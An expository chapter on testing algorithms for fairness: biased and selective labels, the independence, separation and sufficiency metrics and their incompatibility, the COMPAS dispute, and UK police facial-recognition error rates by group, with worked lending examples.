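Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, asked whether the hospital could have justified its algorithm as necessary for accuracy. They searched for other algorithms that would also select 3% of patients, then checked the best candidates on data they had not used in the search. They counted an algorithm as more accurate if the patients it selected in each group were sicker, and as fairer if the difference in sickness between the selected Black and White patients was smaller. They found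 that the hospital could have cut this difference by 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. When they defined accuracy by cost instead, they could not establish that an improvement was possible, so the hospital's defence depends on the same choice of label that caused the problem.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept cost as the label and changed the inputs. They compared a model that used all 150 available variables with one that used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

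When a label is biased, an extra input can improve a model's forecast of the label but worsen its forecast of the fact it stands for, even though more information usually improves a forecast. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed district. If the district has little effect on how often people offend, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since the police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model trained on arrests, with the district as an input, will still give that person the higher risk score, because the police are more likely to arrest them again.

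The illness count is also an imperfect label. It depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often get fewer of those. If Black patients were underdiagnosed more than White patients, the original study understated the bias. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the data with the illness count as its reference, which it acknowledged was imperfect. It found that the cost label's error rates differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. One likely reason is that patients in the programme receive more care, and so cost more at the same level of illness. A decision based on the model can therefore change the label used in later tests.

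An organisation that doubts its label can compare several candidates on a small sample before it pays to collect a better one for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) did this with the three labels in the table above. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased label.

### How a wrong label hides bias

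In the lending example, the model refuses 80 of the 400 people in Group B who would repay. Suppose the lender's file wrongly lists 60 of those 80 as bad risks, perhaps because a clerk treated an earlier refusal as evidence of a bad record. The tester compares the model's decisions with the file.

| Group B | Real figure | Figure from the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Would repay** | 400 | 340 |
| **Would repay and approved** | 320 | 320 |
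| **True positive rate** | 80% | 94% |
| **Accuracy** | 86% | 92% |

The true positive rate for Group A is 90%, so the tester would conclude that the model treats good applicants in Group B slightly better than those in Group A. The model also seems more accurate than it is, because 60 of its mistakes appear in the file as correct refusals.

The same number of wrong labels can distort the true positive rate less if the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. Suppose the file wrongly lists 60 of the 400 good applicants as bad risks, with the same error rate among the approved and the refused. Then 48 of the 320 good applicants whom the model approved are mislabelled, as are 12 of the 80 whom it refused. The measured true positive rate is 272 out of 340, which is still 80%, but the measured positive predictive value falls from 84% to 72%.

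Label errors often correlate with the model's decisions, because developers usually train and test a model on the same kind of record. If past loan officers wrongly marked certain people as bad risks, the model learns to refuse such people, and those refusals are scored as correct in testing.

### Experiments with deliberately damaged data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured how much damage biased labels do compared with other faults in the data. They used seven datasets, including German credit records, COMPAS records, US census data and two collections of medical images. In each dataset they chose a historically disadvantaged group, then either removed some or all of its members from the training data or changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged so that they could see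 the effect on the trained model.

The table shows five of their eight comparisons. Each gap is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points. Proxy strength measures how well the other inputs predict group membership, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction and groups | Gap with undamaged data | Group removed from training | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Proxy strength |
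|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income, men and women** | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| **Chest disease, men and women** | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| **Credit risk, over 25 and younger** | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| **Reoffending, white and Black** | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| **Employment, white and other** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Removing a group from the training data usually made little difference, although many people consider underrepresentation a main cause of unfair models. Only the income and chest disease comparisons showed a statistically significant increase in the gap. Wrong labels did far more harm, especially where the proxies were strong, because a model can then learn to give unfavourable outputs to one group in particular. When the proxies are weak, the model can't tell the groups apart as well, and the wrong labels tend to lower the true positive rate of both. Removing the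 inputs most closely related to the attribute reduced the effect of wrong labels on the gap.

They also combined the two kinds of damage. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the favourable labels changed, leaving the group out of the training data altogether produced a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving any group out. But they suggest that a developer who adds more data about a disadvantaged group should check the labels first. The researchers recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data for testing before using any for training.

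The results are limited because the undamaged test data are the original datasets, whose labels may already be biased. The reoffending data, for example, come from criminal justice records. The experiments show how additional label bias affects a model, but can't show how much bias the original labels contained.

Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias can easily go undetected when the training and test data share it. As a warning sign that doesn't require clean labels, they propose checking whether the model separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in the disadvantaged group. In their experiments, this gap usually grew as they altered more labels, but it barely changed on the COMPAS data. The check also can't distinguish a biased label from a real difference between groups, so a tester still has to find out how the labels were produced.

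### Selective labels

Even a lender with perfect records has no repayment data on the people it refused. Labels are selective whenever a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from credit, medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing. A hospital doesn't learn the result of a test that no doctor ordered, and an employer doesn't see how a rejected candidate would have performed.

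In the lending example, the lender knows that 630 of the 690 people it approved in Group A repaid, and 320 of the 380 in Group B, so it can calculate a positive predictive value of 91% for Group A and 84% for Group B. To calculate the true positive rate, it also needs the number of good applicants it refused (70 in Group A and 80 in Group B), which it can't see. A tester who used only the people with known outcomes would get a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, because everyone in the file received a loan.

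If a new model would approve people whom the old model refused, the lender has no outcomes for them, so it can't calculate even the new model's positive predictive value.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states the general rule that selective labels are not enough, without further assumptions, to calculate a disparity that depends on the true outcome. The remedies below differ mainly in which assumption they need.

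### Random approvals

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. If the lender gives loans to 62 of the 620 people in Group B it would have refused, and eight of them repay, it can estimate that about 80 of the 620 would have repaid. This gives a true positive rate of 320 out of 400, or 80%.

The lender has to choose the people by lottery and offer them the usual terms. The sample also has to be large enough. With 62 people, chance could easily have produced five or 11 good borrowers instead of eight, making the estimate 86% or 74%. The other 54 people default, which costs the lender money and leaves the borrowers with debts and damaged credit records. Lenders may prefer to run the lottery only among applicants just below the threshold, but they then learn nothing about the rest. In fields such as bail, where a wrong release could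 lead to violence, a lottery may be unacceptable.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

If human officers make the decisions, their disagreements can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants from Group B, assigned at random. The strict officer approves 380, of whom 320 repay. The lenient officer approves 480, of whom 350 repay. The lenient officer's 100 extra approvals include 30 extra people who repay, so about 30% of the applicants whom only the strict officer would refuse would repay.

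The random assignment is essential, because otherwise the lenient officer may have had better applicants. The calculation also assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, plus some others. If the two officers look for different qualities, the extra 100 approvals don't correspond to any particular set of people. The comparison also provides no information about the 520 applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses.

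### Imputing the missing outcomes

Imputing an outcome means filling it in with an estimate. Lenders call this reject inference. They train a model on borrowers whose repayment they observed, then use it to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* also considers a version that replaces every applicant's outcome with a prediction, even where the lender knows the actual outcome.

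*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two requirements for an exact estimate. Among people with the same recorded details, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome. Every combination of details must also include both approved and refused people.

Human officers tend to break the first condition, because they notice things that aren't recorded in the file. If an officer refused people who seemed evasive at interview, those people may be worse risks than approved applicants with identical files. Suppose imputation predicts that 124 of the 620 refused applicants in Group B would repay, but only 80 would. The estimated true positive rate of 72% is then too low, and the lender looks more unfair than it is.

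A lender that follows its model strictly satisfies the first condition but not the second, because it refuses everybody below the threshold and so has no approved applicants with similar scores to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. If every experienced officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the tester records such applicants as bad risks. This works if the experts agree because they are right, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the ground truth will include that prejudice.

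### Bounds

A tester who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest values the metric could take. At one extreme, all 620 refused applicants in Group B would have repaid, and at the other none would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives bounds for certain measures when decision-makers saw information that nobody recorded.

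| Assumption about refused applicants | True positive rate, Group A | True positive rate, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 67% to 100% | 34% to 100% |
| **Between 10% and 30% of them would repay, in each group** | 87% to 95% | 63% to 84% |
| **Real figures** | 90% | 80% |

Without any assumption, the ranges overlap so much that the tester can't tell which group the model treats better. Under the assumption in the second row, Group B's rate is at least three points lower wherever the real figures fall within the ranges. The lender might support that assumption with a small lottery or records from other lenders, and anyone who rejects it can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

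### Truth shaped by past injustice

Even labels that match the facts can be a poor standard for fairness, because the facts may themselves result from discrimination. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives an example from lending. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people will have the income to repay a loan. A lender that approves the same share of applicants who would repay, with and without disabilities, will pass the test even though discrimination helped determine who could repay.

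Suppose that 100 of the 600 people in Group B who would default could have repaid if employers had treated them fairly, and that the model refuses 90 of those 100. If repayment is the ground truth, all 90 refusals count as correct, so they do not affect the true positive rate. Critics argue that such a benchmark builds past injustice into the definition of merit, and some legal scholars call metrics that rely on it bias-preserving.

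The usual reply is that a tester can't define an error without a fact to compare the decision with. For instance, nobody could tell that the invented lender has a worse record with good applicants in Group B without knowing who would repay. Chhun and colleagues note that researchers commonly contrast two ethical standards for judging bias, the world as it is and the world as it should be. A tester who rejects the first has to describe the world as it should be in enough detail to use in calculations. A loan also wouldn't give those 90 people the jobs they missed, and many would end up with a debt they couldn't pay.

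The reply justifies measuring errors against the facts, but it doesn't show that a model with equal error rates is fair, because the objection concerns how the facts came about.

How strong the objection is also depends on what the organisation is allocating. Past injustice reduces people's ability to repay, so an accurate lending model passes the disadvantage on. But injustice can also increase people's need for medical care, and an accurate model of need would then send more help to the people injustice had harmed. In the Obermeyer case, Black patients lost out because the developer used a poor proxy for medical need, and a more accurate label would have helped them.

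Kusner and Loftus would use a causal model, a diagram of what influences what, to estimate how people would have repaid without the discrimination. They acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data, so the estimate depends on experiments, expert knowledge and assumptions. A simpler step is to report approval rates as well, which don't depend on ground truth. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the AI model's target, which alternatives they considered and why they thought any substitute was good enough.

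## Comparing outputs with ground truth across groups

A fairness metric reduces each group's confusion matrix to one or two rates and compares them between groups. Most of the many published metrics belong to one of three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. In their formulas, Ŷ is the model's output, Y is the ground truth and A is the person's group. The sign ⊥ means that two quantities are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A vertical bar means that the statement applies among people with the same value of the variable after the bar.

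### The three families

Independence, also called demographic parity, requires the output to be unrelated to the group:

Ŷ ⊥ A

Independence requires a lender to approve each group at the same rate. The lender in the running example approves 69% of Group A and 38% of Group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.55. Calculating this doesn't require ground truth, so a tester can check independence even when the labels are missing or unreliable. But a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would fail, because it would approve 70% of Group A and 40% of Group B, while a lender that approved half of each group by lottery would pass.

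Separation, also called equalised odds, requires the output to be unrelated to the group among people with the same ground truth:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

People who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must people who would default. Sufficiency swaps the output and the ground truth:

Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

People who receive the same decision must have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. The lender's model fails all three criteria.

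| Family | Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Selection rate | 69% | 38% |
| **Separation** | True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| **Separation** | False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| **Sufficiency** | Positive predictive value | 91% | 84% |
| **Sufficiency** | Negative predictive value | 77% | 87% |

The negative predictive value is the share of refusals that are correct. In Group A, 240 of the 310 people refused would have defaulted.

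Separation compares true and false positive rates across groups, and sufficiency compares positive and negative predictive values, so both need ground truth. A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. It can therefore calculate the positive predictive value directly, but it has to estimate the other three rates.

A tester can also check for independence separately among people who share a characteristic the tester considers a legitimate reason for different treatment, such as an income band. Grazioso and colleagues call this conditional demographic parity and warn that it can hide a disparity if the characteristic is a proxy for the protected attribute. The lender that approved every applicant in the north of a city and refused every applicant in the south would pass a test that conditions on district, because both groups have the same approval rate within each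 district.

### Who loses out

The counts in the lending example support three complaints. By the standard of independence, the model is unfair to Group B as a whole, because its members are less likely to get a loan. By the standard of separation, it is unfair to the good applicants in Group B. It approved 320 of these 400 applicants, but would have approved 360 at the rate for good applicants in Group A. Bad applicants in Group B are also less likely to get a loan than those in Group A, but this harms them only if a loan they can't repay would benefit them.

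Under sufficiency, Group A has grounds for complaint, because its approved members repay more often than Group B's, and 23% of its refused members would have repaid, compared with 13% in Group B. But a lender with one threshold for everybody can produce the same figures, so we can't safely infer from them that the lender demands more of applicants from Group A.

Chhun and colleagues work out who would be harmed by the mistakes if a bank enforced each criterion exactly. They imagine 100 applicants from a favoured group, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 from a disadvantaged group, 50 of whom would repay.

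| Criterion enforced | Good applicants refused, favoured group | Good applicants refused, disadvantaged group | Defaulters approved, favoured group | Defaulters approved, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Separation** | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Sufficiency** | 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Under independence, the bank refuses loans to some good applicants in the favoured group and has more defaults in the disadvantaged group. Sufficiency makes the bank more selective in the disadvantaged group, where good applicants are rarer, so it turns away more of the good applicants there. The totals aren't comparable, because the scenarios assume models of different accuracy. In the independence scenario, for instance, the bank ranks applicants perfectly.

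### Which outcome is "positive"

Some metrics use only half of a criterion. In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates and ignores false positives. It suits cases where the main injustice is denying a benefit to someone who qualifies. The three researchers also showed how to achieve it without retraining the model, by applying a different threshold to each group's scores. The lender could lower its threshold for Group B until it approved 90% of that group's good applicants, but it would also approve more bad ones.

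The result of an equal opportunity test depends on which outcome the tester calls positive. If a risk analyst codes default as positive, the true positive rate becomes the share of defaulters whom the model refuses. That share is 80% in Group A and 90% in Group B, so the same model now seems to work better for Group B. But the analyst has measured how well the lender protects itself, not how it treats good applicants. The tester should decide which outcome is favourable before calculating any rates. Full separation avoids the problem because it compares both error rates.

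### Scores and calibration

Lending models usually produce a score before a decision, and sufficiency applies most naturally to scores. A score is calibrated for a group if 80% of the members who score 0.80 repay, and likewise for every other score. A score that is calibrated for each group meets sufficiency, but a score can meet sufficiency without being calibrated. If only 70% of the people who score 0.80 repay in each group, a score of 0.80 means the same thing for both groups but overstates the chance of repayment.

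A crude model can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the lender gives everyone in Group A a score of 0.70 and everyone in Group B a score of 0.40. These scores match each group's base rate, so they are correct on average. With a threshold of 0.60, the lender would approve all of Group A and none of Group B, including the 400 people in Group B who would repay.

Separation can also be tested on scores. The tester compares average scores across groups, first among people who would repay and then among people who would not. Researchers call these comparisons balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of repayment and the outcome, which is 1 if the person repays and 0 if they default. A predicted probability of 0.80 gives a squared difference of 0.04 for a person who repays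 and 0.64 for one who defaults.

In *fairmetrics*, Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) present software that calculates all of these. They demonstrate it on data from intensive-care patients by training a model to predict which patients would die within 28 days and comparing its results for women and men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the model, among those who died** | 62% | 38% |
| **Flagged by the model, among survivors** | 8% | 3% |
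| **Average score of those who died** | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| **Average score of survivors** | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Died, among those the model flagged** | 62% | 66% |
| **Brier score** | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| **Accuracy** | 87% | 88% |

The last three gaps were small enough to be due to chance. A doctor could therefore trust a flag about equally for either sex, but the model missed 62% of deaths among men and 38% among women. A tester who checked only sufficiency or only accuracy would have passed the model.

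### Amounts and more than two outcomes

Some models predict an amount, such as the cost of a driver's insurance claims. Independence then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group, or at least the same average. Separation requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group among drivers whose actual costs were the same, which Chhun and colleagues describe as a more demanding condition. Sufficiency requires, for example, that drivers with a predicted cost of €500 have the same distribution of actual costs in each group.

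Independence and separation also work for models that choose between several categories, if the tester compares the rate for every category. Equal opportunity does not apply to these models because it requires one category to be the positive one. Grazioso and colleagues replace it with two metrics. Diagonal equality compares across groups how often the model correctly identifies each true category, and off-diagonal equality compares how often it makes each kind of mistake.

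The difference matters when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a lender can offer a full loan, offer a small loan or refuse, and it gives the full loan to 80% of the people who qualify for it in each group. It offers a small loan to the remaining qualified applicants in Group A but refuses those in Group B. Diagonal equality holds for these applicants, but the mistakes are worse for Group B.

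### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Its reporters took the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether each person faced a new charge within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "high risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
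|---|---|---|
| **Reoffended (base rate)** | 51% | 39% |
| **Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend** | 45% | 23% |
| **Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend** | 28% | 48% |
| **Reoffended, among those rated high risk** | 63% | 59% |
| **Reoffended, among those rated low risk** | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, the tool underestimated the risk more often for white defendants than for Black defendants.

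Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that July. It argued that a judge needs to know what a rating means, and that a high-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. It also objected that ProPublica had compared error rates between groups with different base rates.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they disagreed about which defendants to compare, so checking each other's figures could not settle the dispute. ProPublica tested separation, which compares defendants who later behaved the same way, and COMPAS failed badly. Northpointe tested sufficiency, which compares defendants who received the same rating, and COMPAS roughly met it. Both relied on criminal justice records, which are an imperfect label for crime.

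### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

Later in 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the dispute with a short piece of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR, FPR and PPV be its true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. Out of N people, the model produces p × TPR × N true positives and (1 − p) × FPR × N false positives. Since PPV is the share of positives that are true, the ratio of false positives to true ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives:

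FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This is true of any model and any group with at least one true positive and at least one actual negative. For Group B in the lending example, it gives an FPR of 0.4/0.6 × 60/320 × 0.8 = 10%, which is correct. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the first term differs and the other two are equal, so the FPR must differ as well. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, which makes the FPR zero in both groups.

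Suppose the lender approves more of the Group B applicants who would repay and more of those who would default, so that both groups have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Good applicants approved** | 630 of 700 | 360 of 400 |
| **Bad applicants approved** | 60 of 300 | 120 of 600 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 630 of 690, or 91% | 360 of 480, or 75% |

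Separation now holds, but a quarter of Group B's borrowers default, compared with 9% of Group A's. Group B has twice as many bad applicants, so approving 20% of the bad applicants in each group gives Group B twice as many bad borrowers. It also has fewer good applicants to offset them.

The same arithmetic accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had identified 62% of reoffenders of each race, and 61% of its high-risk ratings had been correct for each race, its false positive rate would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

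Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in the same year. They considered a score that is calibrated in each group and also meets both balance conditions. Call the average score y for people of whom the predicted fact is true, and x for everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. This rearranges to:

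x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For the lender's base rates, x would have to equal both 2.33 × (1 − y) and 0.67 × (1 − y). That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so the score would have to predict every case perfectly.

### The exact exceptions

Chhun and colleagues state that no model can satisfy any two of the three criteria when base rates differ. This is a good working rule, but each pair has its own exceptions.

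Independence (equal approval rates) and sufficiency (equal predictive values) can both hold only if the groups have the same base rate of repayment. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are either approved and repay, or refused but would have repaid. The approval rate and the two predictive values determine that share, so if all three are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too.

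When two groups have different base rates, a model can satisfy both independence and separation only if its output is unrelated to the truth. A group's approval rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If the groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their approval rates match only if TPR equals FPR, as in a lottery.

Grazioso and colleagues identify another exception, which can occur when there are three or more categories. Suppose borrowers repay on time, repay late or default, and two groups have the same share of defaulters but different shares of late payers. A model can satisfy both criteria if it distinguishes defaulters from other borrowers but treats punctual and late payers alike. Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare in practice, because the model's errors have to exactly match the difference between the groups.

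Separation and sufficiency can both hold for a yes-or-no decision only if the model is always right or always wrong, assuming each group includes people with positive and negative true outcomes. If the tester drops negative predictive value from sufficiency, a model that makes no false positives becomes another useful exception, because its positive predictive value is 100% in every group even if it misses many true cases.

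### How close a model can come

These results rule out exact equality, which no real test requires. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if their conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect, to a degree that depends on how closely the conditions hold.

If the base rates were 42% and 40%, a model with a 90% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate in both groups would have positive predictive values of 77% and 75%. Few people would object to that gap. With the lender's actual base rates of 70% and 40%, the model has to be far more accurate to keep the gaps small. A true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 3% in both groups would give positive predictive values of 99% and 96%, and negative predictive values of 93% and 98%.

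A less accurate model can balance some of the rates if the tester allows a small gap between groups in each. Suppose the lender approved 85% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones in Group A, and 90% and 5% in Group B. The positive predictive values would be 95% and 92%, so the groups would differ by no more than five points on any of these three rates. But the negative predictive values would be 72% and 93%, and the approval rates would be more than 23 points apart. A lender that claims to have balanced the criteria should therefore report every rate.

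### The objection from the spread of risk

In 2018 Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued that error rates are a poor guide to unequal treatment, even when groups have the same base rate. A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread among its members, as well as on how a lender treats them.

Suppose a lender has two other groups of 1,000 applicants, Group C and Group D. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, and it approves everyone who scores at least 0.60.

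| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | 500 people at 0.90, 500 at 0.10 | 500 people at 0.70, 500 at 0.30 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **Approval rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **True positive rate** | 450 of 500, or 90% | 350 of 500, or 70% |
| **False positive rate** | 50 of 500, or 10% | 150 of 500, or 30% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 90% | 70% |

The lender applies the same rule to everyone, yet an applicant in Group D who would repay is three times as likely to be turned down. To raise Group D's true positive rate to 90%, the lender would have to approve about 333 people with a score of 0.30, of whom about 233 would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer that decision-makers estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. In their view, a lender treats people unfairly when it refuses someone from one group at a level of risk it accepts from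 another.

The objection also applies to positive predictive values, which differ by 20 points here. The original lender's counts could also have come from calibrated scores and a single threshold, for example if everyone it approved scored 0.91 in Group A and 0.84 in Group B, and everyone it refused scored below 0.25.

One reply is that the lender is partly responsible for the spread of scores. Group D's applicants may be as varied as Group C's, and their scores may be bunched in the middle because the lender knows less about them. Chhun and colleagues note that disadvantaged groups are often less well represented in the data, which makes it harder for a model to tell good applicants from bad. If rent records would help the model tell them apart, then comparing error rates has revealed a fault that the lender can fix and that checking the threshold alone would have missed.

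Another reply is that a good applicant in Group D who is refused still loses the loan, whatever the statistical explanation, and did nothing to deserve the extra risk of refusal. Also, a common threshold is fair only if the score measures the right thing. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied applied the same cut-offs to everyone, but its score measured cost instead of illness.

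Given this objection, a tester can't infer unequal treatment from unequal error rates alone, but the inequality may still be harmful or avoidable. The tester can learn more by looking at applicants just above the threshold. If they repay at the same rate in both groups, the lender is probably applying the same standard, and the tester can next examine why the groups' scores are spread differently.

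### Police face-matching in the UK

Disputes about fairness in lending and criminal justice are often partly about labels. Labels are easier to establish in face-matching, because testers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes a test of Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers whose identities were known, and about 180,000 custody photographs to search.

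The test included 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the matches above a threshold. A true positive is a search that finds the right person. A false positive is a search that returns somebody when the right person isn't in the database. A positive output is unfavourable here because it can make an innocent person a suspect.

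| Threshold | True positive rate: Asian, Black, White | False positive rate: Asian, Black, White | False positive rate: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.70** | 100%, 99.8%, 99.7% | 43.7%, 51.0%, 11.6% | 71.6% |
| **0.75** | 100%, 99.5%, 99.1% | 18.6%, 23.7%, 2.4% | 38.5% |
| **0.80** | 99.4%, 99.2%, 98.7% | 4.0%, 5.5%, 0.04% | 9.9% |
| **0.85** | 99.2%, 96.8%, 96.9% | 0.2%, 0.6%, 0% | 1.2% |
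| **0.90** | 97.9%, 86.9%, 91.3% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the true positive rates were almost equal, so a tester who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. But the false positive rates were very unequal. The high rate for Black people came mostly from women, as the rate for Black men was 0.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives but created a gap in true positive rates, with the software finding 98% of Asian volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. In this test, a threshold of 0.85 kept both gaps small.

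The size of the gap also depends on whether the tester reports it as a difference or a ratio. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the difference between the Black and White false positive rates falls from 39 percentage points to about five, while their ratio rises from about four to more than 100.

How far an officer can trust a match depends on both these rates and what share of the people searched for are in the database. Suppose 10% are, and police run 1,000 searches for Black women at 0.80. The software would find 99 of the 100 who are in the database and return false matches for 89 of the other 900, so nearly half of the searches with a result would be wrong. For White women, the figure would be about one in 100.

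A false match usually harms a person in the database, most often one of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted photograph. The distribution of false matches across groups therefore depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory gave each group equal weight in the searches, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and White men 4%. When it reweighted the searches to match police arrests, the shares were 9% and 29%. Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests, so they were still far over-represented among the false matches.

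Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained about losing leads because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been false, but the test results suggest that a stricter threshold loses genuine ones too.

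The Home Office has not disclosed the current threshold. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a true positive rate above 99% at the police's setting. In the published results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The department relies on trained staff to check every match and has bought a replacement algorithm. Cognitec told Biometric Update that newer versions of its product had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

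Human checks don't always work. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know they had to treat a facial recognition match as a lead rather than as evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, citing a Guardian report).

The test may also understate the number of false matches in police work. Most of the test photographs were clear, but police often search with stills from security cameras. The national database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test used, and a larger database gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

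Database size also matters for live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimates that, as long as false alerts are rare, a watchlist one-tenth the size produces about one-tenth as many. With 180,000 faces on the watchlist and a threshold of 50 on the system's own scale, the false positive rate was 1.7% for Black volunteers, 0.2% for Asian volunteers and zero for White volunteers. At a threshold of 55, only three people triggered false alerts, too few to show whether the groups differed.

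The two systems also differed in whom they missed. At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec software found Black men least often of the six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. At a threshold of 55, the Corsight software found them most often, although that difference could be due to chance. Results for one algorithm are therefore a poor guide to another, and the thresholds use different scales. Campaigners complained that Essex Police had justified a setting of 0.6 for its Corsight system with a figure from tests of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

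## Whether the attribute itself changes the output

The lender in the running example approves 69% of Group A and 38% of Group B, but these figures don't show why. Its model might lower a person's score for belonging to Group B, or it might never receive group membership as an input and rely on incomes that are lower in Group B. To find out what the attribute itself does, a tester has to separate four claims.

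| Claim | How to check it | The lender, if its model never receives the group |
|---|---|---|
| **The attribute is an input** | Read the list of inputs | False |
| **Changing the attribute changes the output** | Run a flip test | False |
| **The attribute acts through proxies** | See whether the other inputs both predict the group and affect the output | Possibly true |
| **Errors differ by group** | Compare the confusion matrices | True, since it refuses 10% of good applicants in Group A and 20% in Group B |

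These claims are easy to confuse. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023), a sample report on a mock credit model, contains three checks. Its chart of influential features lists gender and race among the model's eight inputs, which settles the first claim. Its summary describes fairness as making the same decision even if an attribute is changed, which is the second claim.

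Its technical fairness test compares how often the model's predictions were wrong for men and for women, without changing anyone's recorded gender. It uses the negative predictive value and the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The gaps between the genders were 0.6 to 4 percentage points. Both measures belong to the sufficiency family, so small gaps mean that a prediction is about equally reliable for men and women. They don't show that the model would make the same decision about a woman if her file said she was a man.

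### The flip test

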